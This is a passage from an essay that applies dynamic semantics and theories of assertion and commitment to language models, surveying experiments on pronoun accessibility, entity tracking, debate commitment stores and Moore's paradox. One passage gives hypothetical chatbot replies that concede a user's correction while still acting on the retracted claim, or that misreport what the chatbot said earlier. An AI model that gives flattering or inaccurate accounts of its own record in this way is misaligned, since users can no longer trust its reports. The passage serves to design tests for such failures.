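The accessibility rule is too strict for some everyday sentences. In an example from *Modal Subordination* (Roberts 2015), Gretel warns Hansel, "A wolf might come in. It would eat you first!" She has no particular wolf in mind, and "a wolf" sits in the box that "might" creates, so "it" should have no antecedent. But the warning clearly means that if a wolf came in, it would eat Hansel first. If Gretel continues with "I saw it prowling around outside earlier", she must have a particular wolf in mind.

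Roberts calls this modal subordination. The second sentence contains a modal such as "would", which describes the situation the first sentence raised, and the pronoun is within the modal's scope. The first sentence doesn't need a modal. It can be a negation, as in "John doesn't have a car. It would be in the garage", or a directive, as in "Get a cat. It would take care of the mouse problem in your basement". Users of chat assistants rely on this too. In "Add a dessert. It should have no nuts", the pronoun refers to a dessert that doesn't exist yet.

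The assistant can therefore continue its promise with "I'll explain it, too". The new sentence adds explains(a, e) to the right-hand box, where the error is accessible. The assistant has now promised more, but the promise is still conditional on a draft. Roberts makes the same point with a speaker who says how bad Edna will feel if she forgets to fill the birdfeeder, and then adds, "The birds will get hungry." The speaker is not committed to the birds actually getting hungry.

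For promises, it matters whether the second sentence must be conditional or merely can be. Klecha (2011), in *Optional and Obligatory Modal Subordination*, argues that this depends on whether the sentence uses "will" or "gonna". "Don't go near that bomb! It'll explode!" means that it will explode if you go near it, whereas "It's going to explode!" can also mean that it will explode regardless. "Go check the incubators. The eggs are gonna hatch" is fine, but "The eggs'll hatch" sounds as if checking them would make them hatch. In Klecha's analysis, "will" has to refer to a situation already under discussion, much as "it" has to refer to a thing already under discussion, while "gonna" doesn't need to.

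The assistant could follow its promise about the draft with either "I'll send you a style guide" or "I'm going to send you a style guide". If Klecha is right and nothing else is under discussion, the version with "I'll" promises the guide only to a user who sends a draft. The version with "going to" leaves open whether the guide depends on the draft. An experimenter could check whether a model sends the guide when no draft arrives, but would first have to ask people how they understand the two versions, since Klecha relies on judgements of example sentences. Many users would probably expect the guide either way.

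### Why "no" works like "not"

In a dialogue, the other speaker can also make a referent unavailable. Krifka points out in *Propositional discourse referents and anaphora in dialogue* that if A says "Bill has a car" and B answers "No", B can't go on with "It is black", but B can after answering "Yes". Rejecting an assertion blocks reference just as negation does. Similarly, after a question such as "Does Bill have a car?", the car becomes available only if the answer is yes.

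Krifka explains this by giving the proposition its own discourse referent, with the car's referent inside it. "Yes" refers back to the proposition and affirms it, which lets later sentences refer to the car as long as A doesn't object. "No" refers back to the same proposition but affirms its negation, so the car stays unavailable. "Okay" also makes the car available, but "I doubt it" doesn't. Even "so" can make it available, as in "It is not clear whether Bill has a car. If so, it is black."

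This gives an unusually well-controlled test for a language model, because both transcripts contain the words "a car" and differ only in "yes" or "no". "It is black" should be less probable after "no" than after "yes". The accessibility experiments below do not test this, since each of their items has a single speaker.

### What people and models accept

*When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity* (Schuster and Linzen, 2022) tested the accessibility rule on OpenAI's early models GPT-2 and GPT-3. It compared how probable "and it was the best thing at the picnic" was after "Michael baked a cake" and after "Michael didn't bake a cake", relative to the neutral continuation "and it's not a big deal". As the rule predicts, the continuation that needs a referent was relatively less probable after "didn't", "wants to" and "failed to" in almost all items, but replacing "I know that" with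 "I doubt that" had no systematic effect. A model could pass this test simply because negated clauses in ordinary text often come before an "it" that refers to nothing. The paper therefore also used sentences like "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat", followed by a remark about "the dog" or "the cat". All the models had trouble with these, and their successes were not systematic.

Some human answers also broke the rule. After "Michael wants to bake a cake", participants often chose "and it was the best thing at the picnic". Several commented that they thought the past tense was a grammatical mistake. With "it will be" instead of "it was", the sentence would have been an ordinary case of modal subordination. After "I doubt that Carla got a pet rat", many chose "It is very noisy at night", apparently reading it as a reason for the doubt.

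Later tests covered more of the theory. *LIEDER* (2024), by Zhu and Frank, added requirements such as uniqueness, which rules out "the dog" once a text has introduced two dogs. Zhu and colleagues built the largest set, with 9,816 sentences using "every", "if", "whenever", "not" and "or". They tested six models: four from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and two older OpenAI models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. Of their 104 human participants, 85 passed an attention check. Each participant chose the more acceptable of two sentences in 66 trials, 22 of which were experimental.

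For "every", "if" and "whenever", they scored the models by a difference of differences. "Every farmer worked in the field before he dreamed of the harvest" is fine, because "he" is still within reach of "every". Moving "he" into a new sentence should therefore make it much less probable. After "a farmer", the move should matter less. Writing p for the probability, a model gets an item right if

p("every", one sentence) − p("every", two sentences) > p("a", one sentence) − p("a", two sentences)

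The researchers thought that simply comparing the probability of "He dreamed of the harvest" after "a farmer" and after "every farmer" was too lenient a test. For negation, they did compare the probability of one continuation after two contexts. For "or", they compared the probabilities of whole sentences, corrected for length and word frequency.

| What the test predicts to be better | Models | People |
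|---|---|---|
| "A farmer worked..." over "Every farmer worked...", before "He dreamed of the harvest" | About 75% right for Llama, lower for the OpenAI models, all above chance | Almost always right |
| "John owns a donkey, and he beats it" over the version with "if" or "whenever", before "It is a big one" | Almost always right | Less often right, but above chance |
| The same, before "He also feeds it" | Right | The reverse |
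| "The farmer owned a cow" over "The farmer didn't own a cow", before "It was just away on the meadow" | Right | Right |
| "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow" over "The farmer didn't own a cow", before the same words | Three models had trouble, and two of them had it the wrong way round | Less often right, but reliably above chance |
| "Either there was no manuscript, or it was hidden" over "There was no manuscript, and it was hidden" | Almost always right | Right |
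| The same "or" sentence without "either" over "There was no manuscript, and it was hidden" | About chance | Right more often than any model |
| The same "or" sentence without "either" over "Either there was a manuscript, or it was hidden" | The reverse | No clear preference |

Some of these predictions come from later revisions to the theory rather than Kamp's original 1981 rule. In "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow", the cow lies two boxes deep, so the original rule makes it inaccessible. In "Either there was no manuscript, or it was hidden", the rule should make the manuscript inaccessible for two reasons, since it lies under a negation and in the other half of the "or" sentence. Speakers accept "it" for both the cow and the manuscript, and the revised theory allows this. A model that gave "it" a low probability after the double negation would follow the 1981 rule more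 closely than people do.

But the models' errors don't seem to follow the rules of an older theory. When Zhu and colleagues put "in fact" before the continuation, most models did better on double negation, but all of them now gave "In fact, it was just away on the meadow" a higher probability after "The farmer didn't own a cow" than after "The farmer owned a cow". People's choices hardly changed. "In fact" probably often follows a negation in ordinary text. "Either" seems to have had a similar effect in the "or" sentences, though neither expression changes which referents are accessible.

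People went against the prediction for "He also feeds it", but the fault probably lies more with the prediction than with their judgments. In a parallel example from Roberts, "He buys a cup of coffee, too" follows a sentence about Fred's habit of buying a muffin to eat at the office, and it means that he buys the coffee whenever he buys the muffin. The present tense describes a habit, which is enough for modal subordination, so "He also feeds it" can mean that John feeds any donkey he owns. This explains why people accept the sentence after the conditional, but not why they like it better there than after "John owns a donkey, and he beats it".

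More recent experiments mostly test something else. *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that research comparing models with people has given relatively little attention to whole texts. *DiscoTrack* (Bu, Levine and Zeldes, 2025) asked several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, whether two phrases in a document refer to the same thing, and the pairs that don't were chosen to be confusing. GPT-5 was right 61% of the time without examples and 73% with a few. When asked to count how often a text mentions a given person or thing, including by pronoun, it gave the exact number only about 8% of the time. The counting result bears on the theory only indirectly, because a model can follow who "she" is throughout a text and still miscount.

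*When Context Misleads* (2026) tested language models with the word "again", which requires that something has happened before. The models gave the words of a sentence with "again" a higher probability when an earlier distractor matched the sentence, even in texts where the sentence made no sense. Their probabilities also predicted how hard people found such texts to read, so people may share this weakness. In tests of accessibility, mentioning a car may likewise make "it" more probable, whether or not the car is accessible.

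### Tracking objects inside the network

These experiments measure only a model's answers or the probabilities it gives to words. Researchers have also examined activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a text. One method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact from the activations, such as whether the apple is in Box 1. Another, called an intervention, is to change the activations and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

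In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Li, Nye and Andreas probed models for the states of people and things described in a text. According to Zhu and colleagues, the probes revealed interpretable structures in identifiable places, which supported the claim that models track entities as a text unfolds. Kim and Schuster's *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023) removed shortcuts that could have made the task too easy. Its texts describe the contents of seven boxes and then a series of changes, such as "Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2." The model must then complete "Box 1 contains the...". Models could do this to some extent, and later work found that training on computer code helped considerably.

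Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used the same task to find out when a model works out a box's contents. If the model updated a record after every sentence, its activations at the end should show where each object is, whichever box the question is about. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the location of any object were right less than 30% of the time for objects the text had mentioned (chance is about 12%). Probes for whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time (chance is 50%). So the model seems to gather the information it needs only when it reaches the question. It also doesn't apply the changes one after another from layer to layer.

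Dynamic semantics is compatible with this if it describes only the result of a series of updates, c[φ₁][φ₂] and so on, because a program can calculate that result at any point. Kamp's theory is stronger, since it describes a representation that the hearer extends with each sentence. CodeLlama-13B doesn't seem to do that. The evidence is limited, though, because the probes were linear, so they can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and the models completed texts without writing out any reasoning. A model that writes "Box 1 now contains the peach and the watch" after each step has an updated record in its own text.

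The way the model handled removals is more damaging to the idea of discourse referents. Tang and colleagues found a "remove tag", a signal that makes the removed object less likely to appear in the answer. Their probes could read it at both the object's name and the box number. Erasing it at the object's name often brought the object back into the answer, while erasing it at the box number had no effect on the removed object. The intervention showed that the model doesn't use the information about which box the object left, at least not at the box number, although a probe alone would have suggested that it does.

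If the tag is attached to the object's name rather than to a particular object in a particular box, the model should make predictable mistakes. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations and counted how often the model wrongly omitted the object.

| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object isn't in the box named | The hat is in Box 3. After "Remove the hat from Box 0", what is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
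| Two objects have the same name | There is a pill in Box 0, and a jar and another pill in Box 3. After "Remove the pill from Box 0", what is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Someone puts the object back | The peach is in Box 1. After "Remove the peach in Box 1" and then "Put the peach in Box 0", what is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The hat is the weakest evidence, because a sensible reader might suppose that whoever gave the order meant Box 3. The pills are a better test. In a discourse representation structure they are two referents, x and y, that both meet the condition "pill", and removing x leaves y where it is. The models often behaved as if there were only one entry for the word "pill". Erasing the tag restored the missing pill in about three quarters of the failures in both models, so the tag was a large part of the cause. Erasing it helped CodeLlama-13B in only 24% of the peach failures, probably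 because the model also has to get the order of the two changes right. The larger model rarely made that mistake, so these results may not carry over to today's much stronger models.

Related research examines whether models track what different characters believe, which they would need to do to keep a separate record for each participant. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash and colleagues traced a mechanism they call a lookback. According to the summary in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), the model returns to an action that a character observed and binds together the character, the object and the object's state. Whether this happens depends on what the character could see. The 2026 paper separates the place where the model holds the answer from the mechanism that selects between a character's belief and reality. It takes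 no position on whether any of this amounts to a belief. Philosophers have proposed further criteria for belief, including accuracy, coherence and use. Finding which activations affect an answer doesn't settle whether a model meets those criteria or whether it has a commitment.

The box texts contain no "every", "if" or "or", so they don't show whether a network represents accessibility. Zhu and colleagues suggest applying the same methods to their own sentences. An experimenter could look for a signal that differs between "The farmer owned a cow" and "The farmer didn't own a cow", swap the two signals, and see whether "It was just away on the meadow" becomes more probable after the negated sentence. Even then, the signal might respond only to the word "not". If it also gave the right results for double negation and for Krifka's "yes" and "no", it would be a good candidate for a discourse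 referent.

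## What a speaker becomes committed to by asserting something

An ordinary disagreement, like the water-gate example, requires a separate record for each speaker. Suppose the assistant says that the soup is vegetarian and the user, who has seen the recipe, answers that it isn't. Neither accepts the other's claim, so the context set still contains both worlds where the soup is vegetarian and worlds where it isn't. But the user can now ask the assistant to back up its claim. And if the assistant later lists chicken stock among the ingredients, it contradicts itself, whereas the user could list it without contradiction.

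### Vouching for a claim

*Commitments, beliefs and expectations in conversation* (Van der Leer, 2026) gathers counterexamples to a traditional view that to assert something is to express a belief and intend the hearer to share it. On that view, each speaker's record could be a list of beliefs. But a teacher running an emergency drill can tell the class "This is an emergency", although nobody believes it and the teacher doesn't want them to. A market trader in Marrakech says that a souvenir costs 100 dirham when both sides know he will take less. A speaker can also convey a belief without asserting it. A professor who writes in a reference only that the student has nice handwriting lets the reader know that the student is unsuitable. If someone objects, the professor can reply that she was careful not to say that.

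The alternative is that an assertion creates a commitment, which is a public obligation to act in line with the claim, defend it if challenged, and take the blame if it turns out to be false. Krifka, in *Layers of Assertive Clauses*, compares a false assertion to a cheque that the speaker's account doesn't cover. The speaker loses credibility, and the hearer has a reason to believe the claim because they know the speaker wants to avoid this loss. On this view, the hearer's belief results from the commitment and isn't part of what asserting is.

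Krifka supports the commitment view by observing that "I believe Max snores loudly" is weaker than "Max snores loudly". If assertions only expressed beliefs, the two should be equally strong, at least for people who know what they believe. On the commitment view, a speaker who says "Max snores loudly" vouches for the snoring, while one who adds "I believe" vouches only for a state of mind, which is much harder for anyone else to disprove. Even "I am absolutely certain that Max snores loudly" is easier to defend than the plain sentence.

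The linguist Bart Geurts, whose work van der Leer draws on, treats a commitment as a relation between two people, written C*xy*(*p*). Suppose Alice tells Charlie that he is smart, and tells Bob, out of Charlie's hearing, that Charlie is stupid. She has committed herself to opposite claims, but to different people. Geurts thinks people make commitments mainly so that others can plan around them. This is true of both promises and assertions, but a promise to be home by noon expires at noon, whereas an assertion has no natural end. Someone who has said that the soup is vegetarian remains answerable for it until they take it back.

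Van der Leer's logic turns this into an update rule. It gives each speaker, for each addressee, a set of worlds that the speaker may treat as actual in dealing with that addressee. Asserting p removes the worlds where p is false. This is Stalnaker's rule, except that it applies to the speaker's own set and takes effect whether or not anyone accepts the claim. The addressee comes to believe p only if the speaker believes what they vouch for and the addressee believes what the speaker believes. A speaker who contradicts themselves empties their own set but doesn't change anyone else's. The logic is designed to allow this, because otherwise it couldn't represent someone who breaks a commitment. In the number-guessing games, ChatGPT contradicted itself and so emptied its set, while the player, who only made guesses, had committed to nothing.

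### Commitment stores

The philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed in 1970 that a theory of dialogue should include a commitment store for each participant, a public list of the propositions that the participant has committed to. Rules determine how each kind of move changes the lists. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses a later system of this kind, which Henry Prakken published in 2006 and which has six moves.

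| Move | Example | Effect on the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|
| Claim φ | "The soup is vegetarian." | Adds φ |
| Why φ | "Why do you think it's vegetarian?" | None |
| φ since S | "It's vegetarian, since the stock is made of vegetables." | Adds the reasons S |
| Concede φ | "I accept that it's vegetarian." | Adds φ, which the other speaker had claimed |
| Retract φ | "I take back that it's vegetarian." | Removes φ |
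| Question φ | "Is the soup vegetarian?" | None |

The system also restricts how speakers can reply. After a claim, the other speaker can ask why, make the opposite claim, concede or ask a question. A speaker asked "why φ?" can give reasons for φ or retract it. Speakers can retract φ only if it is in their store. Otherwise, the same words only declare that they have no commitment on the matter.

A disagreement is now easy to represent. "The soup is vegetarian" is in the assistant's store and "The soup isn't vegetarian" is in the user's. Each store is consistent, and only their combination is not. If the user concedes instead, both stores contain the assistant's claim. (Some theories add the Table, where a proposal waits for the other person's response.)

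### Commitment spaces

A store records what speakers have already committed to, but an assertion also restricts what they can say next. Krifka (2017), in *Conditional Assertion in Commitment Spaces*, represents both. The notation S⊢φ means that speaker S vouches for φ and so risks losing credibility if φ is false. A commitment state is a set of propositions that the participants take to be shared at some point in the conversation. When S asserts φ, this adds the proposition S⊢φ to the state. The hearer may then infer φ, but the speaker can cancel this inference, as in "Believe it or not, Fred was at the party."

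A commitment space C is a set of such states. One of them, the root √C, is included in all the others and represents the conversation as it stands. The other states are continuations, ways in which the conversation could develop. An assertion keeps only the states that contain everything in the root plus the new commitment:

C + (S⊢φ) = {c ∈ C : √C ∪ {S⊢φ} ⊆ c}

Let A be the assistant, U the user and v the proposition that the soup is vegetarian. Start with an empty root.

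1. The assistant says that the soup is vegetarian. The root becomes {A⊢v}. The continuations in which the user agrees or disagrees are still there, but the ones in which the assistant vouches for the opposite are gone.
2. The user says that it isn't vegetarian. The root becomes {A⊢v, U⊢¬v}, which is consistent because two different people are doing the vouching.
3. The assistant now says that the soup isn't vegetarian. If one speaker cannot vouch for both a claim and its opposite, no continuation contains A⊢¬v, so the update is undefined.

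Krifka has a separate rule for the third case, which adds the new commitment to the largest part of the root that is compatible with it. This removes A⊢v and gives {A⊢¬v, U⊢¬v}. If the assistant had also said that the menu costs 84 euros, that commitment would stay, because keeping the largest compatible part means giving up no more than necessary. The rule therefore predicts that a model that takes back its claim about the soup should still stand by the price, unless the price depended on the soup being vegetarian.

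Sometimes there is no single largest part. Suppose the assistant has said that the soup comes from a certain cookbook and that everything in the book is vegetarian. If it now says that the soup isn't vegetarian, it could be giving up either claim, and the user can't tell from the new claim alone which one it still stands by. The assistant can make this clear with an explicit retraction, such as "I was wrong about the cookbook."

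Krifka's spaces also distinguish denying a claim from declining to make it. "I don't claim that Fred spoiled the party" leaves the root unchanged and removes the continuations in which the speaker claims that he did. The speaker hasn't asserted anything about Fred, but if they later blame him, they have to go back on what they said.

Van der Leer objects that this framework treats every unexpected move the same way, as requiring a return to an earlier state. But we expect people to disagree with each other now and then, much more than we expect them to contradict themselves. Van der Leer therefore calls a move admissible if it leaves no participant with inconsistent commitments. The user's denial is admissible, though less cooperative than agreement. The assistant's reversal is inadmissible as long as its first claim stands.

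### What a speaker owes after changing position

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, quote the philosopher John MacFarlane's rule that, roughly, anyone who asserts p commits to withdrawing the assertion if someone shows that p is untrue. The formal theories differ on what withdrawal requires. With commitment stores, claiming the opposite adds a new entry but keeps the old one, so the speaker must retract the old claim separately. With Krifka's rule for contradictions, the new claim itself removes the old one. Both theories predict that a speaker who has properly changed position no longer relies on the old claim.

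Chat models often change an answer when a user objects, which these theories don't count as a failure. "Are you sure?" gives no evidence that the claim is false, so MacFarlane's rule doesn't require the model to withdraw it, but Prakken's protocol lets a speaker retract in response to any "why?". A model that changes its answer must retract the old one, whether it moves from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. The share of answers that a model changes under pressure measures how firm it is and, if we know the right answers, how accurate, but not whether it keeps track of its commitments.

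For that, we need to look at how the reply presents the change and what the model does afterwards. Suppose the user objects that the soup isn't vegetarian, and the assistant gives in. It could reply in several ways:

- "You're right, I was wrong about the soup." This is an explicit retraction.
- "The soup contains chicken stock." The new claim replaces the old one without any sign that there was an old one. Krifka's rule allows this, but a system of stores requires more.
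- "You're right, it contains chicken stock. It will be perfect for your vegetarian guest." The assistant has retracted the claim in words but still acts on it.
- "As I said, the soup contains chicken stock." The assistant misreports its own record.

The third reply shows why an apology is weak evidence. "You're right" is a common way to begin a polite answer, and a model could produce it without changing anything that depended on the old claim. A good test would therefore include two further questions. "What did you first tell me about the soup?" should still get the answer that it was vegetarian, since the model did say so, even if it later retracted the claim. "Which of these dishes can I give my vegetarian guest?" should get an answer that leaves out the soup. A model that only copies from the transcript may well pass the first and fail the second. The experimenter would also need a version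 of the conversation in which the user never objects, to check that the model would otherwise have recommended the soup.

### Debates with explicit stores

Robinson and colleagues' debates bear indirectly on this prediction. Their program keeps a commitment store for each debater and shows both to the language models taking part. After each turn, a language model sorts every sentence into one of the six moves and updates the speaker's store. A debate ends when a debater retracts their opening claim or concedes the opponent's. Otherwise it is a draw after 40 turns or, if a human is taking part, after 30 minutes.

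Robinson and colleagues ranked 13 computer science students and nine language model set-ups that took part in 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in Britain. The set-ups used GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each on its own, as a team of agents that drafted and selected sentences, and as a team that could also look up arguments in a database. When 3,234 people compared excerpts for persuasiveness, all nine set-ups ranked above every student. When the ranking was based on wins and losses, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. The two set-ups that readers had found most persuasive, the GPT-4o and Grok 3 teams with the database, dropped to 13th and 14th.

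Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models are better at sounding persuasive than at arguing logically, but the second ranking may not measure logic. A debater loses by retracting or conceding, so one that never does either cannot lose, however bad its arguments are. The models also judged whether their own moves were losing ones, and their instructions listed conceding and retracting as the least persuasive things to do. A model that followed these instructions would avoid retractions even when it should make one. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that models may differ in how readily they admit defeat.

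The stores were not very reliable either. In a test on 60 sentences, the models that sorted the moves scored about 0.6 out of 1. Much of the error came from confusing "why" with "question", which matters little because neither move changes a store. But when GPT-4o didn't have to recognise "why", its score rose only to 0.76–0.78. A bigger gap in the update rules is that, before adding a claim, the program checks whether the store already contains something similar but not whether it contains the opposite. A debater could therefore hold contradictory commitments without the program detecting it.

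Since every debater had a store, the experiment can't show whether having one makes a model more consistent. To find out, an experimenter could hide the stores from half the models and count how often each group contradicts an earlier claim without retracting it.

### Moore's paradox

In 1942, the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." Both halves could be true, since people forget things, and it isn't absurd to say the same of somebody else. The absurdity arises only when speakers assert both halves about themselves.

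The oddity of saying "p, but I don't believe p" looks like evidence that assertions express beliefs. Krifka replies that the commitment view can explain it too. Vouching for something you don't believe is risky, so hearers can normally assume that a speaker who vouches for a claim believes it. Adding that you don't believe it defeats the purpose of vouching. Van der Leer derives the clash formally from the assumption that speakers believe what they vouch for. A commitment to p then brings a commitment to believing p, which the second half of the sentence contradicts. The derivation fails when the speaker is openly insincere. An actor playing Claudius in *Hamlet* can't say "I am the king of Denmark, but I don't believe I am" without stepping out of the role, although nobody in the theatre thinks the actor believes the first half. Van der Leer suggests that acting as if one were sincere may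 be enough to cause the clash.

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 language models judge such sentences. Eleven were open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the other was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Each ran with and without written reasoning before its answer. The researchers took 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each a Moorean ending ("but I don't believe that"), an ordinary one ("but that's okay") and a contradictory one ("but it isn't"). They then asked whether it made sense for someone to say each sentence sincerely. Except for Haiku with reasoning, the models ranked the sentences as people had in an earlier experiment: ordinary highest, then Moorean, then contradictory. Rewording the second half, or putting other material between the two halves, generally didn't make the models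 more accepting, so they had not simply memorised a string of words.

The next test kept the sentence but changed what Robin was doing. A teacher asks each student to read out the sentence on their worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed", and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." She is reading the first half aloud, not vouching for it, so the sentence should be acceptable. The two controls were the ordinary sentence and "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first half is not on the worksheet. The table shows how many percentage points the classroom setting added to the share of "yes" answers.

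| What Robin says | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The Moorean sentence, with the first half read aloud | +53 | +40 |
| The ordinary sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

The effect is largely specific to the sentence that Robin reads. Without reasoning, the classroom setting makes the models somewhat more accepting in general, so perhaps 25 to 30 of the 40 points are due to the reading. With reasoning, nearly all of the effect is due to the reading. This directly tests the prediction that the oddity depends on asserting the sentence, which held for most of the models.

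### Knowing a rule and applying it

Zheng and colleagues then asked how the models reach these judgements. A listener could imagine the situations in which someone would say the sentence, and judge it odd if there are hardly any. If so, the probability of a situation s after hearing an utterance u should be proportional to P(s) × S(u | s), where P(s) is how likely the situation was beforehand and S(u | s) is how likely a speaker in that situation is to say u. The researchers constructed 12 situations that differed in the facts, in Robin's evidence and beliefs, and in whether she was asserting, reading aloud, teasing or misspeaking. For each situation, the models rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences. Separately, they rated how likely each situation was, given what she had said.

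In one situation, Robin has good evidence that something is true, but a feeling stops her from believing it. For example, she might know from the inspection results that a glass skywalk is safe and still expect it to give way. If people should assert only what their evidence supports, she can say the Moorean sentence "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." If they should assert only what they believe, she has to say that it isn't safe. As speakers, the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models mostly gave answers that fit the second rule. They had Robin say that the skywalk was unsafe, and nearly all of them ruled out the Moorean sentence. As listeners, however, most of the same models treated the Moorean sentence as something that someone in her position might well say.

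Such mismatches were common. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning mode had a listener that matched its own speaker in every situation. Without reasoning, listeners accepted between 2% and 34% of the situations their speakers had ruled out, depending on the model family. With reasoning, this rose to between 27% and 58%.

Some of the mismatch may come from how the researchers measured it. They treated a sentence as ruled out if its share of the ratings fell below a cut-off, which varied by model from 4% to 15%. Suppose a speaker would choose the Moorean sentence 3% of the time in the skywalk situation and 1% of the time in each of the other eleven, so that it counts as ruled out in all twelve. If the situations are equally likely to begin with, a listener who reasons correctly from these rates should still give the skywalk a probability of 3/14, or about 21%, after hearing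 the sentence. The listener can therefore find the skywalk fairly likely without ignoring the speaker, because the speaker is even less likely to choose the sentence in any other situation.

The models' written reasoning provides separate evidence, with 47% of 1,741 reasoning traces naming Moore's paradox. Without context, 70% rejected the sentence by citing the paradox or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief. When a context made the sentence acceptable, the models usually reinterpreted it, for example by treating the first half as a report of what some notes said. The models never reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she was entitled to assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers, though they caution that a trace may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

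This conclusion seems a little too strong. Part of knowing a rule is knowing when it applies, and most of the models correctly stopped applying this one when Robin was only reading aloud. The skywalk case is less clear. Claude Haiku mentioned the rule in every trace about it and rejected the sentence in about half of them, which Zheng and colleagues count as stubbornness. But anyone who thinks people should assert only what they believe ought to reject the sentence there, and Haiku followed that rule as a speaker. The models name a famous puzzle, which is better evidence of recall. A less famous sentence, such as Krifka's "You are my brother, but don't complain in case this is not true", would make it harder to rely on memory. Krifka's sentence is odd because the speaker vouches for a claim and refuses the consequences. It would also test the commitment view more directly, since the belief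 view doesn't readily explain its oddness.

These judgements are all about Robin, so they don't show whether a model treats its own earlier assertions as binding. The retraction tests would measure that.

### Can a language model be committed to anything?

Many philosophers would say that a language model's outputs don't commit it to anything, because it doesn't make assertions. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out four objections to the idea that chatbots assert things: they may not understand their sentences, may lack beliefs and intentions, may be unable to keep track of what their listeners think, and may not be subject to the norms of assertion. The last objection bears most directly on commitment. In a version by Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, a speaker can only assert something if others can penalise it for getting things wrong. People can keep track of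 a chatbot's credibility, and training can make the chatbot sensitive to their verdicts, but losing credibility isn't bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn compare the chatbot to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings, which corrects the thermometer without punishing it.

Williams and Bayne call chatbots "proto-asserters" rather than concluding that they are incapable of assertion. Chatbots defend their claims, explain them, mostly avoid contradicting them and take them back when corrected, much as people do. Williams and Bayne compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day, whom they also call a proto-asserter, though for different reasons. The child understands some of what it is saying and partly grasps the norms of assertion, and there may be no exact moment when its answers become assertions.

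*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) leaves less room for a middle position. It starts from Robert Brandom's theory that to assert something is to take up a position in a practice where people keep track of each other's commitments, demand reasons and impose sanctions. Models produce sentences that enter this practice, but only people do the tracking. On this view, having a commitment depends on a speaker's position in the practice rather than its ability, so a more capable model is no closer to having one. Fenoglio writes that "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

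Cappelen and Dever, by contrast, predict that existing theories of assertion will prove too dependent on incidental features of human beings, and that philosophers who set those features aside will find a notion of assertion that fits machines. They don't develop one, partly because one of them doubts that assertion is a useful category at all. Williams and Bayne reply that the main work, constructing the new theory and showing that it is better than the old ones, still has to be done.

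Most of the predictions above don't depend on whether a model is answerable for what it asserts. For example, a theory of commitment stores predicts that if a speaker says "The soup is vegetarian" and then changes their mind, later replies will stop relying on the first claim. We can check this in a transcript. By Fenoglio's argument, a model that passed every such test would still have no commitments, but the argument gives no reason to expect the model to fail.

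Krifka's explanation of why hearers believe assertions does depend on who is answerable, because it assumes that the speaker has something to lose. If a chatbot has nothing to lose, its vouching gives the user no reason to believe it, and the user has to rely on something else, such as its record of accuracy or the company behind it. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In terms of C*xy*(*p*), the ruling made the airline *x*, even though the chatbot had produced the words.

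If the company holds the commitment, conflicts like the one between Alice's two conversations are an everyday problem. A chatbot may tell one customer that a discount is available and another that it isn't. The company is then committed to both claims, and each customer can hold it to what the chatbot told them. But neither transcript contains a contradiction, so a model that works from only one transcript has nothing to retract.

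## How a proposal becomes an agreement

A claim that nobody has answered yet is one of the speaker's commitments but not part of the common ground. Farkas and Bruce (2009), in *On Reacting to Assertions and Polar Questions*, describe how it gets from one to the other, using a record with four parts:

- Each speaker's commitments are the propositions that this speaker has publicly vouched for and the others haven't accepted.
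- The Table is a stack of sentences that still await an answer, with the latest on top.
- The common ground contains what everyone has accepted, along with shared background knowledge.
- The projected set contains the common grounds that would result if the participants settled everything on the Table in the expected way.

A speaker who asserts p adds p to their own commitments, puts the sentence on the Table, and adds p to each common ground in the projected set. A speaker who asks whether p also puts a sentence on the Table but makes no new commitment, and the projected set then has one common ground with p and another with its negation. A conversation can't end naturally until the Table is empty.

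Suppose the common ground is cg and the assistant says that the soup is vegetarian (v). The user might accept this, deny it, or ignore it and ask whether the table needs candles (k).

| Latest utterance | Assistant's commitments | User's commitments | The Table | Common ground | Projected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant: "The soup is vegetarian." | v | None | The claim | cg | cg + v |
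| User accepts: "Good." | None | None | Empty | cg + v | cg + v |
| User denies: "No, it isn't." | v | ¬v | The claim and the denial | cg | cg + v + ¬v |
| User ignores it: "Do I need candles?" | v | None | The claim, with the question on top | cg | cg + v + k, and cg + v + ¬k |

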